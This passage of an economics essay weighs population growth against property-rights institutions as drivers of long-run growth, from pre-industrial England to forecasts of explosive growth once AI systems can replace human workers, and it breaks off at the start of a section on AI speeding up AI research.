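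Kremer's feedback can accelerate growth only if λ/(1−φ) exceeds land's exponent in production. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that this exponent was 0.54 in England before the Industrial Revolution and fell to 0.29 by 1860. Kremer's ratio of 2 is well above both values. The ratio of one third from American research data is below the first and barely above the second. If that ratio held in the past, population alone could not have produced accelerating growth until after industrialization had begun.

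### How population responded to growth

The other half of the feedback, from technology to population, was slow. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that doubling incomes raised English population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. After a plague, the population took more than a century to recover half the loss. Incomes could therefore stay high for centuries before population growth brought them back down, which may explain golden ages such as those of ancient Rome and Song China.

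Economists disagree about why England's population rose from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. Bouscasse and colleagues can explain most of the increase by higher incomes, provided they count the additional days people worked. Crafts and Mills attribute much of the late eighteenth-century surge to earlier marriage and less epidemic disease. The first explanation implies that economic growth produced most of the additional people, while the second implies that many of them would have been there anyway and technology had to improve fast enough to support them.

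Crafts and Mills estimate the fastest population growth that would have left wages unchanged. They put this limit at 0.4% a year before 1760 and 1.5% afterwards. In their simulation, the population surge would have cut wages to 12% of their 1780 level by 1840 if the old limit had still applied, though they acknowledge that people would have changed their behaviour long before wages fell that far. With the new limit but without the surge, wages would have grown by 1.15% a year between 1780 and 1840, instead of 0.15%. Within a single country and over a lifetime, a larger population mainly held wages down, even if it added to the world's stock of ideas.

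### The case for 1688

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argued that England's political settlement after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced King James II, made property secure and so permitted sustained growth. People invest less if a ruler can change the rules and seize the proceeds. Institutions have to make it difficult for a king to break a promise to respect property, because otherwise he will break it when he needs money for a war that threatens his throne.

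The Stuart kings before 1688 often broke their promises to lenders. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest but refused to return the money, and his lenders waited until 1628 to be repaid. In 1672 Charles II suspended payment on more than £1 million of debt. After 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change its agreements, Parliament represented people with wealth to protect, and judges no longer depended on the king. Parliament also set aside specific taxes to pay the interest on new loans.

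Lenders responded quickly. Government debt grew from about £1 million (2–3% of national output) in 1688 to nearly £17 million (about 40%) in 1697. The government paid 14% interest on long-term loans in 1693, about half that by the end of the decade and 3% in the 1730s. Trade in short-dated securities rose from £300,000 a year in the early 1690s to £11 million in the early 1710s.

This is strong evidence that lenders trusted the government more, but much weaker evidence that the change raised economic growth. North and Weingast conceded that data on general economic activity were too sparse for a major test, that the economy had been expanding before 1688, and that older common-law rights might eventually have constrained the kings anyway. Much of the borrowed money paid for wars with France. North and Weingast thought these wars made Britain the leading power, but they cited research suggesting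 that British growth rose substantially only after the long series of wars ended.

### Was property already secure?

In Bouscasse and colleagues' simplest model, productivity rises by 34% between 1600 and 1680, before the Glorious Revolution of 1688. Growth was only 0.3 percentage points a decade faster after 1680 than in the preceding forty years, a difference that adds up to about 4% by 1810. The Civil War, which began in 1642, did not produce a radical change either. If the estimated date for the start of growth is right, neither event can have caused it, but there is a 27% chance that growth started after 1680, so the Glorious Revolution cannot be ruled out.

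Clark questioned whether 1688 made private property safer. Interest on government debt mainly reflects the risk that the government will not repay, while the risk of losing private property should show up in the price of land. Suppose a field earns £5 a year in rent and buyers want a 5% return. They will pay £100 if they feel secure, but only about £83 if they also fear a 1% chance each year of losing the field. If the settlement of 1688 had removed such a fear, land prices would have risen relative to rents. In a 1996 article, Clark examined returns on farmland and on rent charges, which were perpetual debts secured on land or buildings. He found no such change around 1688 and concluded that property had been secure long before. North and Weingast had argued that private interest rates followed public ones, but had almost no data on private rates from before 1688.

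The economist Luis Angeles was also sceptical in a 2011 review, which considered two ways safer property could have raised growth, through more capital and through more invention. A calculation with Bouscasse and colleagues' model suggests that the first effect was limited. It uses their pre-1760 estimate of 0.23 for capital's exponent in production and assumes that capital wears out at 10% a year. If the interest rate for every private borrower had fallen from 14% to 3%, as it did for the government, output per worker would have had a one-time rise of about 20%. If private rates had fallen only from 6% to 4%, the rise would have been about 4%. Invention could have raised growth for longer, but many English inventors never patented or earned little from their patents.

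A weaker version of the argument could still be true. North and Weingast claimed that the constraints on the Crown were necessary for development to continue, not that they started it. Productivity growth that began under the Stuarts might have faded, as it did in earlier golden ages, if kings had kept seizing wealth. The English series cannot test this because the Stuarts lost, so there is no record of how productivity would have changed if they had won.

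### Legal change before 1600

Earlier changes in property rights fit the timing better. Bouscasse and colleagues cite the historian Robert Allen, who described these rights as developing gradually over the 600 years before 1688. From the twelfth century, royal courts helped freeholders gain full ownership of their land. Serfdom collapsed after the Black Death, when landlords competed for scarce workers, and the Crown later gave tenants more protection against eviction. By the sixteenth century, many small farmers had strong enough rights to their land to profit from improving it.

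In this account, population influenced institutions because a fall in the number of workers helped to free the serfs. A smaller population therefore contributed to growth, the opposite of the scale effect. Other economists argue that trade, which also expanded around 1600, led merchants to demand secure property rights.

The dates alone cannot confirm any of these explanations. Printing spread after 1450, Henry VIII sold the monasteries' land in the sixteenth century, and London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670. Each of these changes came early enough to have contributed to growth from 1600. A legal process that lasted 600 years would also fit growth starting in 1500 or 1700, so it can explain why growth was possible in England but not why it began around 1600.

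## Are growth-promoting institutions products of population and markets?

English property rights developed over centuries, and the law alone cannot explain why. One possible explanation is that larger populations and markets create better institutions. Jones's model takes π, the share of output paid to inventors, as given, so his accounting attributes every rise in π to institutions. If population growth caused the rise, it should be attributed to the scale effect instead.

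### How the split could disappear

Suppose π grows in proportion to N^ψ, where N is population and ψ is the percentage by which π rises when population rises by 1%. If the labour force is a constant share of the population, the idea production function becomes:

new ideas per year = constant × N^(λ(1+ψ)) × A^φ

Jones's accounting gives a factor of 245 for π and 108 for population. Both are already raised to the power λ, so λ cancels out:

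ψ = ln 245 / ln 108 = 5.50 / 4.68 ≈ 1.2

With λ at 3/4, a 1% larger population would then raise the flow of ideas by about 1.6% instead of 0.75%. Doubling the population would triple the flow instead of raising it by 68%. Population would account for 88% of the total increase (in logarithms), past ideas for the other 12%, and institutions for none.

This relationship could not have continued for long, because π cannot exceed 100%. If π was 5% in 1900, when the population was 1.6 billion, a ψ of 1.2 implies that it was about 20% in 2000, for which Jones uses a population of 5.3 billion, and that it would reach 100% at around 20 billion. The 20% figure is hard to believe, because advanced countries report spending about 3% of output on research and development.

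### Why a correlation cannot establish the link

Two quantities that both rise over 25,000 years will be correlated whether or not one causes the other. The inferred values of π also rose at different times than population did. The table compares the intervals at the start and end of each span.

| Span | Population | π | Implied ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000–10,000 B.C. to 5000–4000 B.C. | × 1.5 | × 110 | 12 |
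| 5000–4000 B.C. to 1800–1900 | × 180 | × 1.1 | 0.02 |
| 1800–1900 to 1900–2000 | × 1.8 | × 12 | 4.3 |
| Whole period | × 490 | × 1,500 | 1.2 |

Almost all of the rise in π came in the first and last spans, when population grew little. In between, population grew 180-fold, but π ended nearly where it had started. A line fitted in logarithms to the 11 intervals between 5000 B.C. and 1900 that have a positive π gives a ψ of only about 0.1. The other ten have a π of zero and all date from after 500 B.C., when at least 100 million people were alive, so including them would lower the estimate.

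Causation also runs from π to population. If two worlds start with the same population but the second pays inventors twice as large a share of output, then over a period when ideas grow by 10% in the first world, they grow by about 17% in the second. With land earning a third of output, population at subsistence rises with the cube of technology, so it grows by 33% in the first world and 59% in the second. The second world then has 20% more people and twice the π. Someone who assumed that population caused the difference in π would calculate a ψ of 3.9, although its true value in this example is zero.

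Trade, printing or literacy could also have raised both. A convincing test would need a change in population or market size unrelated to institutions, and a measure of what inventors earned afterwards. Nobody has such data for the distant past, so the case for a positive ψ rests on theory and particular episodes.

### Property in land and animals

People have less reason to define property rights in something plentiful. Demsetz (1967), in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights*, argued that private rights arise once their gains exceed the costs of setting them up. If ten families hunt in the same forest, a family that leaves a beaver to breed gives up the whole fur but can expect only about a tenth of the later gain. While furs are worth little, the resulting overhunting does little damage, and marking out territories isn't worth the effort.

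His example is the Montagnais, a people of eastern Canada. The anthropologist Eleanor Leacock found no evidence of private land holdings in two early accounts of them, one by the Jesuit missionary Paul Le Jeune, who spent the winter of 1633–34 with them, and another from 1647–48. The fur trade then made furs more valuable and hunting more intensive, and by the early eighteenth century families around Quebec had begun to hold their own hunting territories. Demsetz did not measure the trade's effect on hunting but wrote that one could "safely surmise" it.

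The example is better evidence for an effect of markets than of population, because European demand raised the value of furs without any increase in the number of Montagnais. As Econlib's *Toward a Constitutional Theory of Property Rights* summarizes the argument, people also devise private property in response to changes in the cost of arranging it. Demsetz argued that the peoples of the American plains did not develop similar rights because the grazing animals there wander over long distances, while beavers stay in one place.

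In *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth* (1965), the Danish economist Ester Boserup argued that population growth is the main cause of changes in farming and land rights. Where land is plentiful, farmers clear a plot, plant it for a year or two and leave it fallow for twenty years or more. As the population grows, they shorten the fallow, until they plant the same field every year. A family that plants one plot a year and rests each plot for twenty years needs 21 plots, while a family that plants the same plot every year needs one. Families that keep returning to the same field have more reason to improve it and to claim it permanently, so private holdings replace the group's general right to use its land.

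Boserup's theory explains well why dense societies often have strong land rights, but inventors need a different kind of protection. Neighbours can see where a field ends and who ploughs it, but a rival can copy a spinning machine without taking the machine itself. A society can therefore have secure farms and still leave its inventors unpaid. Inventors do benefit from secure property in general, so Boserup's mechanism helps them, but only indirectly.

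### Invention pays more in a larger economy

Jones remarked that a large world economy makes property rights more valuable. In his equations, raising π by a given percentage adds a number of ideas proportional to N^λ, and each idea benefits N people. If λ is 3/4, and income per person and the stock of ideas are held fixed, the total benefit is proportional to N^1.75. A reform is therefore worth 56 times as much to a population ten times as large. If the larger population also needs ten times as many judges and clerks, the benefit per unit of cost is still 5.6 times as high.

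This gives a society a stronger reason to reward inventors, but that does not mean it will. Most of the benefit goes to people who will buy cheaper goods, while the decision may belong to a king who gains more from selling monopolies.

Larger markets may also raise inventors' pay without any change in the law. In *The evolution of markets and the revolution of industry*, Desmet and Parente (2012) argue, like Peretto, that industry takes off once the market reaches a critical size. In a larger market, firms sell a greater variety of goods, so each good has closer substitutes and customers become more sensitive to its price. Profit per unit falls, so firms have to sell more to cover their fixed costs. These larger firms gain more from a cheaper production method because they save money on every unit, while the cost of developing the method doesn't depend on how much they sell.

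In their model, a firm chooses how much to lower its production costs in each 25-year generation:

growth in the firm's productivity per generation = (E − 1)/c − 1

E is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%, and c measures how expensive innovation is. If the formula gives a negative number, the firm does not innovate. In the 2009 working paper of the same name, Desmet and Parente calibrated the model to England between 1300 and 2000 and set c at 4. With that value, innovation begins when E passes 5, at which point the price is 25% above the cost of making one more unit.

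They also calculated how much later England would have industrialized under other conditions.

| Change to the English economy | Delay |
|---|---|
| Farm productivity 10% lower at the start | 250 years |
| Farm productivity growing 25% more slowly | 75 years |
| Cost of operating a firm 25% higher | 175 years |
| Cost of innovation 25% higher | 550 years |
| Population and land both halved | 450 years |

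Desmet and Parente interpret higher costs of operating and innovating as the effect of worse institutions. When operating costs rise by 25%, the economy needs 25% more industrial workers to reach the same E. When innovation costs rise by 25%, E has to pass 6 instead of 5, which takes about 2.1 times as many industrial workers. The delays are long because the workforce grows by only about 0.13% a year before the take-off. A modest difference in institutions can therefore matter as much as a doubling of the market. But the costs stay fixed as the market grows, so the model does not attribute better institutions to a larger market.

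It does suggest that part of π may not measure institutions. Before the take-off, no industrial labour goes into innovation. With the calibrated values and long-run growth of 1.5–2% a year, about 12% does. Inventive work takes up a larger share of the economy only because the market has grown, but Jones's method would count this as better institutions.

Some evidence from the early United States supports this. Desmet and Parente cite research by the economic historian Kenneth Sokoloff, who found that patenting was more common in areas with larger markets, although the same patent law applied everywhere. In 1850 the average woollen firm had 38.7 workers in New England, 14.5 in the Mid-Atlantic states and 6.5 in the rest of the country. More densely populated areas also industrialized first. These areas differed in other ways, such as access to water power, so the comparison does not isolate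 the effect of market size.

The model matches England's growth in income and population and its move out of farming between 1750 and 1950, none of which Desmet and Parente used to set the parameters. It does less well on the fall in price markups over cost, the mechanism that sets it apart. Markups fall by only 7% in the model, whereas one study estimated a fall of 67% in the United Kingdom since 1870, though Desmet and Parente do not consider the two figures directly comparable.

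### Markets are not the same as population

Market size depends on income, transport and trade barriers as well as population. To answer the objection that larger countries do not grow faster, Desmet and Parente compare England with France on the eve of the Industrial Revolution. France had far more people, but only 13% of them lived in towns, compared with 23% in England. By their rough count, each country had about two million townspeople, who produced most of the industrial goods. English farms were also twice as productive as French ones, and by the 1750s an English coach covered about 100 kilometres a day, twice as far as a French coach.

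This defends the theory but gives up the claim that population creates institutions. If tolls, guilds and bad roads keep markets small, institutions help determine the market size that is supposed to explain them.

Guilds, associations of craftsmen that could keep machines out of their trade, are the best-studied example. In separate work, Desmet and Parente ask why this resistance ended sometime in the eighteenth century and not earlier. They argue that larger markets first gave craftsmen a reason to form guilds and later made the guilds too weak to resist.

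Suppose a machine costs £1,000 a year and saves £1 on each piece of cloth, and craftsmen would spend up to £500 a year to stop it. If the market buys 800 pieces a year, the machine would lose money, so the craftsmen have nothing to oppose. At 1,200 pieces it would make a profit of £200, too little to overcome their opposition. At 2,000 the profit would be £1,000, enough to compensate them in full with money left over. Desmet and Parente found a similar pattern in Italian data from the fourteenth to the nineteenth century, with guilds becoming more common as markets grew and then declining.

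Klaus Desmet, Avner Greif and Stephen Parente shifted the emphasis from market size to competition between the guilds of different cities in *Spatial competition, innovation and institutions* (2020). They observed that market size alone cannot explain why England industrialized nearly two centuries before China. In their theory, a guild that controls an isolated city can ban a machine and keep its customers. If cloth from a neighbouring city is cheap to bring in, a ban would drive away the guild's customers, so its members stop resisting the machine. When calibrated to the degree of competition between cities in England and in China, their model reproduced the approximate date of industrialization in both.

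In this theory, better roads and lower tolls weaken guilds even if the population stays the same. A larger population does not weaken them if it is spread over separate local markets, so population growth explains the decline of guilds only to the extent that it brought markets together.

### Trade did not improve institutions everywhere

*The Rise of Europe* (2005), by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, tests whether growing markets improve institutions. Britain, France, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain gained access to Atlantic trade after 1500. The paper measures prosperity from 1300 to 1850 by the share of people living in towns, and rates how far each country's institutions limited its ruler's power on a scale from one to seven. Atlantic trade raised prosperity more in countries whose rulers faced limits before 1500.

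They explain this by who received the profits. In Britain and the Netherlands, private merchants grew rich enough to demand further limits on the ruler and better protection of property. In Spain and Portugal, the crown controlled much of the trade and used the income to strengthen itself. Growing markets can therefore lead to better or worse institutions depending on the institutions a country starts with, so no single value of ψ describes all countries.

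The study covers only five Atlantic traders, and its ratings for the fifteenth century depend on historians' judgement. The English dates are at least consistent with it. Productivity growth began before the Civil War, which fits the Marxist historian Christopher Hill's view that economic change helped to cause the political change. But England already had a parliament that merchants could use, and trade did not create it.

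In *The Origin of the State* (2022), Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali argue that the rise of a much older institution, the state, depended mainly on the type of crop people grew. The usual theory is that productive farming created a surplus that could support rulers. Farmers harvest grain at a known time and store it, so a tax collector can find it and take it. Cassava and similar roots are harder to tax because they can stay in the ground until a family needs them and they rot soon after harvest.

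To test this, Mayshar and colleagues used several sources, including records on pre-colonial societies around the world. They compared places where the soil and climate favoured grain with places that favoured roots, since people could not choose their climate. Societies that grew grain developed more levels of political authority, while more productive land had no similar effect. Productive land supports a dense population, so density alone probably did not create states. But the finding does not concern inventors, and a state strong enough to collect taxes can protect inventors' profits or take them.

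Comparing countries also tests ψ more directly than it tests the scale effect, because ideas cross borders but a court enforces patents only within its own territory. If population created good institutions within each country, larger countries should have paid inventors a larger share of output. If ψ were 1.2, eighteenth-century China, with about thirty times Britain's population, would have had a π more than 50 times Britain's, but China had no patent system. Venice, a city of perhaps 100,000 people with a larger territory around it, passed a general patent law in 1474, and England confirmed its own in 1624, when it had about five million people.

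The lower Yangtze, China's most commercial region, had many more people than England. But Desmet and Parente cite research showing that its markets were less integrated than England's and that its income and farm productivity had been declining since the seventeenth century. A loss of people can also improve institutions, as the end of English serfdom after the Black Death suggests.

Institutions may still respond to the combined population of countries that trade and copy each other's laws. That would explain why patent laws spread across Europe and America within about a century, after a few places had tried them. But ψ would then be a property of the whole world, and we have only one world history to learn from.

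### How much belongs to scale

Kremer's regression suggests an upper limit on population's effect through institutions, because it measures population's total effect. With Jones's parameters, ψ must be about 0.56 to match its result. Garfinkel's version, which stops at 1700, is inconsistent with a positive ψ. Jones inferred π from the same population series that Kremer used, so the regression is not an independent check.

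The table shows how different values of ψ would change the split of the increase in new ideas. Past ideas account for 12% in every row.

| ψ | Basis | Part of π's contribution due to population | Population's total share | Institutions' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Jones's accounting | 0% | 40% | 47% |
| 0.1 | Intervals from 5000 B.C. to 1900 | 9% | 44% | 43% |
| 0.25 | Intermediate value | 21% | 50% | 37% |
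| 0.56 | Kremer's regression | 47% | 63% | 25% |
| 1.2 | Population explains all of π | 100% | 88% | 0% |

A value of ψ around 0.25 seems the most reasonable guess. The fur trade, the shortening of fallow and the decline of guilds all suggest that ψ is above zero, while comparisons between countries make a value near 1.2 implausible. Crediting population with about a fifth of π's contribution would be enough to make population the larger factor, though institutions would still account for more than a third of the total.

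About 30 of the 47 percentage points credited to institutions come from the rise in π by 5000–4000 B.C., when population had grown by only half and farming was spreading. The domestication of plants and animals could explain that rise better than either rewards for inventors or population size, and this may be the largest uncertainty.

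## What the models predict when AI replaces human labour

In Kremer's model, growth accelerated as long as higher output led to more people, and it stopped accelerating when births fell. If AI systems can do human work, firms could spend part of any additional output on building more of them, so the number of workers would again rise with output, even if births did not.

### The link that AI could restore

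Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, based a forecast for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, on this argument. Until about 1880, he argues, labour, capital and technology were all accumulable, meaning that more output led to more of each. Doubling all three more than doubled output, so growth accelerated. Once richer parents began to have fewer children, more output still led to more capital and technology, but no longer to more labour. Capital and technology alone could not keep growth accelerating, because each new idea took more research than the last.

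Davidson imagines that Google announces robots that can do anything a worker can at a lower cost. Firms reinvest output in robots, which produce more output and find more ideas, and this restarts the feedback loop that ended around 1880.

The same argument works if we treat AI as capital. Today, additional laptops raise output only until everyone who can use one has one. If AI systems could do the users' work too, firms could keep adding machines without running out of people to operate them. In many models, the crucial condition is an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1, which means that enough machines can replace any worker.

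### What the growth models predict with and without AI workers

Davidson compared the models economists use to project growth with those that explain growth in the distant past. Most projections to 2100 assume that technology improves at a constant rate, so they extend the recent trend without explaining it. He found steady growth surprisingly hard to explain, because most models produce it only if one parameter has an exact value, such as φ = 1 in Romer's model.

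Davidson considers semi-endogenous models the best explanation of the recent growth trend, and thinks there is about a 75% chance that population growth is its ultimate cause. Peretto's theory doesn't require a parameter to have an exact value, because new firms spread research more thinly whenever it becomes more productive. But it also implies that the number of firms grows faster than the population, and that output would become infinite if a government banned new firms. Davidson finds both implications implausible.

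| Model | Without AI that replaces workers | With AI that replaces workers |
|---|---|---|
| Technology improves at a fixed rate | Income per person grows 1–2% a year to 2100 | Explosive growth, if doubling labour and capital doubles output |
| Semi-endogenous models | Growth slows as population growth slows | Explosive growth |
| Jones; Galor and Weil | Growth stops accelerating once births fall | Explosive growth |
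| Kremer's feedback; Roodman | Explosive growth within decades, if people still had more children as output rose | Explosive growth |

The predictions in the last column hold for parameter values that Davidson considers realistic, but only if AI can replace workers in nearly all tasks. In a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, replacing workers in a fixed set of tasks speeds up growth temporarily, and growth stays higher only if machines keep taking over new tasks.

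Davidson estimated a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would be developed in time to cause explosive growth this century, and a more than one-in-three chance that such AI would cause it. Multiplying these, he concluded that explosive growth this century was more than 10% likely. His best estimate was about 30%. These figures are judgements, and the first predates today's AI systems. Economists in a survey he cites expected income per person to grow by 2.1% a year until 2100, but the survey did not mention advanced AI.

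### Davidson's answer to rival accounts of the past

Davidson notes that most research on very long-run growth explains the Industrial Revolution as a single change, such as Hansen and Prescott's switch to production that needs no land. He argues that this view makes explosive growth less likely but cannot rule it out unless its supporters explain why growth jumped before and cannot do so again.

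Davidson cites Kremer's comparison of isolated regions as evidence for the feedback between people and ideas. As evidence against it, he notes that Roodman's model, which relies on that feedback, failed to predict how fast output grew around the Industrial Revolution. He concludes that the feedback was probably important but that structural changes also mattered. He does not test whether better institutions caused those changes.

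Growth may instead have stopped accelerating because ideas became harder to find, in which case adding workers might not restart the acceleration. Davidson answers that, in the models he examined, growth would have kept accelerating in the twentieth century if population had kept responding to output, even with ideas becoming harder to find at the observed rate. With the American research data, this holds if a tenth of output went to inputs such as land, but not if a third did.

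### When AI labour makes growth explode

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give the condition. In Jones's notation, output is A^σ × L^β × X^(1−β), but L now includes AI workers and machines as well as people, and X is whatever investment cannot increase. Suppose L rises by 1%:

- Output rises directly by β%.
- The additional researchers eventually raise the stock of ideas by λ/(1−φ)%, which raises output by a further λσ/(1−φ)%.

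If the two effects add up to more than 1%, the additional output pays for more than 1% more AI workers, and each round of growth is larger than the one before. This happens when:

λσ/(1−φ) > 1 − β

The right-hand side is the fixed-factor share, so the condition is the same as θ > 0, Jones's condition for an industrial revolution. Erdil and Besiroglu set σ to 1 and take λ/(1−φ) to be 0.32, based on American research data. With these values, growth explodes if fixed inputs earn less than 32% of output.

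The table gives θ for σ = 1. The last three rows use the φ that the American data imply for each λ, with the ratio rounded to one third.

| λ | φ | λ/(1−φ) | θ if fixed inputs earn 1/3 | θ if fixed inputs earn 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 (Jones's values) | 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.17 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 1.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 0.75 | −1.25 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.23 |
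| 1 | −2 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.23 |

Evidence on the scale effect therefore matters for AI only through the ratio λ/(1−φ). A low λ does not rule out an explosion if φ is high enough, and the American data imply the same result whichever λ one assumes. Combining λ = 0.2 with φ = −2 would make θ negative at either share, but productivity would then have grown far more slowly than it did. With the American ratio, the outcome depends on how much of the economy still relies on inputs that cannot grow. Modern economies use less land than farming societies did, so a tenth is probably the better guess for this share, but scarce energy or minerals could raise it.

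The relative importance of population and institutions affects the forecast through λ/(1−φ). Kremer's value of 2 may be too high because he left out inventors' pay, but even the much lower American value meets the condition if fixed inputs earn a tenth of output.

Erdil and Besiroglu recognize that anyone who sees institutions as the deeper cause of growth should be less confident that more labour is enough. They still find the argument persuasive, even if the model describes the past badly. That is reasonable for the part about AI workers multiplying as output grows, because it does not depend on history. But the strength of the effect depends on λ and φ, which have to be estimated from the past. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

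### Fast growth without an explosion

Growth can exceed 30% a year without accelerating forever. Erdil and Besiroglu show this with a model in which technology never improves and no input is fixed. The growth rate depends on the share of output invested and the cost of building an AI system that does one person's work. They put this cost at about $15,000, based on estimates of the brain's computing power and of hardware prices. At that cost, an economy that invests 20% of its output grows 30% a year.

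By their formula, growth would be about 13% at a cost of $50,000 and 6% at $150,000. These figures assume AI that can do everything an average worker does. Fixed inputs would also slow growth over time. With 100 times as many AI workers and machines but the same technology, growth that started at 30% would fall to 19% if fixed inputs earn a tenth of output and to 6% if they earn a third. So even if θ is zero or negative, growth could be extremely fast for years before it slowed.

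### How much more could better pay for inventors add?

In Jones's model, the yearly flow of ideas is proportional to π^λ × L^λ, where π is the share of output paid to inventors and L is the labour force. He assumed that π was 5% in the twentieth century, and it cannot exceed 100%. With λ = 3/4, the most that a higher π could do is multiply the flow of ideas by:

20^(3/4) ≈ 9.5

Even this can't be reached, because at 100% nobody would be making goods. If π is really 3%, close to what advanced countries report spending on research, raising it could multiply the flow of ideas by at most about 14. Jones estimated that the rise in π from the earliest period to the twentieth century multiplied the flow by 245.

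AI labour has no such ceiling. A 20-fold increase in the number of researchers would also multiply the flow by 9.5. If AI labour grew by 30% a year, that increase would take about 11 years, and another 11 years would multiply the flow by 9.5 again. Energy, chips or money might run out, but AI labour has no mathematical maximum, whereas a share of output cannot exceed 100%.

In the growth equation derived from Kremer's model, better pay for inventors changes only when growth explodes, but AI labour can determine whether it does, because it makes the number of workers depend on output again.

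Even if institutions contributed more than population to past growth, AI's effect need not be small. Institutions may have contributed so much because π started close to zero and had a long way to rise. The comparison assumes, however, that AI systems can do all of an inventor's work, including the parts that depend on other people.

### Weak links

In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) now expects growth to accelerate much more slowly than these conditions suggest. Jones thinks it quite possible that AI will speed up growth but argues that "weak links" will delay it. People have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. Jones points out that computers invert matrices almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. In *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026),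 Conversable Economist interprets the article as predicting only modest effects in the medium term.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, turned this idea into a model in which every task is essential. Even unlimited output of some tasks leaves total output finite. Let η be the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of output, total output is multiplied by:

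(1 / (1 − s))^(η/(1−η))

They prefer η = 0.3. The table applies the formula to software, which is about 2% of American output, and to all work that people could do remotely on a computer, which they estimate at about a third of output.

| η | Gain from infinite productivity in software | Gain from infinite productivity in all cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.61 | 3% | 89% |
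| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

These are one-time gains, and they are small if η is low. But the gain from cognitive work is more than twelve times as large at η = 0.75 as at η = 0.3, and it is infinite if η is 1 or more, so the forecast depends heavily on a number that economists cannot measure well.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that American businesses would have lost at least 87% of their later productivity growth if they had stopped automating additional tasks in 1950. Machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's, so most of the gain came from giving more tasks to machines.

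Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to find out when machines took over each task. If the tool overstated the speed of automation by a factor of two, the minimum gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The history is therefore less certain than the 87% suggests.

### How slowly an explosion can begin

Jones and Tonetti then let machines do research as well as produce goods. Whether growth explodes depends on a number they call Φ, the percentage by which output per person eventually rises when research spending rises by 1%:

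Φ = λ/(1−φ) × (percentage rise in output per person from 1% more ideas)

Research spending is a constant share of output, so if Φ exceeds 1, each 1% rise in output leads to a further rise of more than 1%. The calibration uses λ = 1 and φ = −2, which makes the first term one third. The two scenarios differ in how much more productive new ideas make machines.

| | AI continues past automation | All machines improve like computers |
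|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly gain over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Rise in output per person from 1% more ideas | 2.9% | 6.2% |
| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth of income per person | 2.5% in 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Outcome | Growth rises very slowly toward 19% a year | Infinite income around 2060 |

In the first scenario, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above the old trend. In both scenarios, people are still needed for a share of tasks that shrinks but never reaches zero. If 3% of tasks always require people, growth eventually falls to a low rate that depends on how fast people improve. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes even in the first scenario, but the three paths look the same for 75 years.

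Φ is less reliable than its two decimal places suggest. Jones and Tonetti show that one can also estimate it by dividing productivity growth from automation and better workers (about 2.9% a year in the first scenario) by output growth (3%). This assumes that research spending grew only as fast as output. If research effort instead grew by 5% a year because inventors' share was rising, Φ would be about 0.6 in the first scenario and 1.2 in the second. So if institutions contributed more to past growth, the feedback from AI is weaker, although growth in the second scenario would still explode.

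Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), written after a talk by Jones, gives 13% growth by 2040 for their fastest scenario, so they may have raised that estimate. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) also attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to weak links.

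### Models that include investment in AI

Jones and Tonetti base the speed of automation on the past. In *GATE* (2025), a model by the research organisation Epoch AI, that speed depends on how much the economy invests in computing power. Investment buys chips and pays for research into better chips and software. More computing power for training lets AI do more kinds of tasks. More computing power for running the trained systems adds digital workers to the tasks AI can already do. The extra output then pays for more investment.

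GATE's forecasts depend on assumptions that users choose, including how well AI and human tasks substitute for each other and how costly it is to build factories and data centres quickly. Users can add a fixed input such as land or natural resources, which corresponds to the fixed-factor share in Jones's condition. They can also assume that investors ignore part of the value that AI research has for everyone else, which resembles weak appropriability and leads the economy to invest too little.

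Research in the model improves only chips and AI software, so AI never helps to invent a better drug or a cheaper building material. This simplification probably makes predicted growth too slow. The basic version also assumes that a planner with perfect foresight chooses all investment for society's benefit, which probably has the opposite effect.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), research in each sector makes research in other sectors more productive. Growth explodes if these links and the extra research that higher output pays for outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In the paper's simulation, output reaches infinity within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors. Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario takes decades longer, partly because machines have to take over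 the remaining tasks first. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

In a revised review of such models, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production alone would dramatically raise growth, because machines could build more machines, but that automating research alone might not. This fits the condition that output must be able to add labour for growth to explode.

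### Can software alone speed up AI research?

AI companies already use AI to improve AI. This could cause progress in AI to accelerate without more chips or human researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, studied when this would happen.

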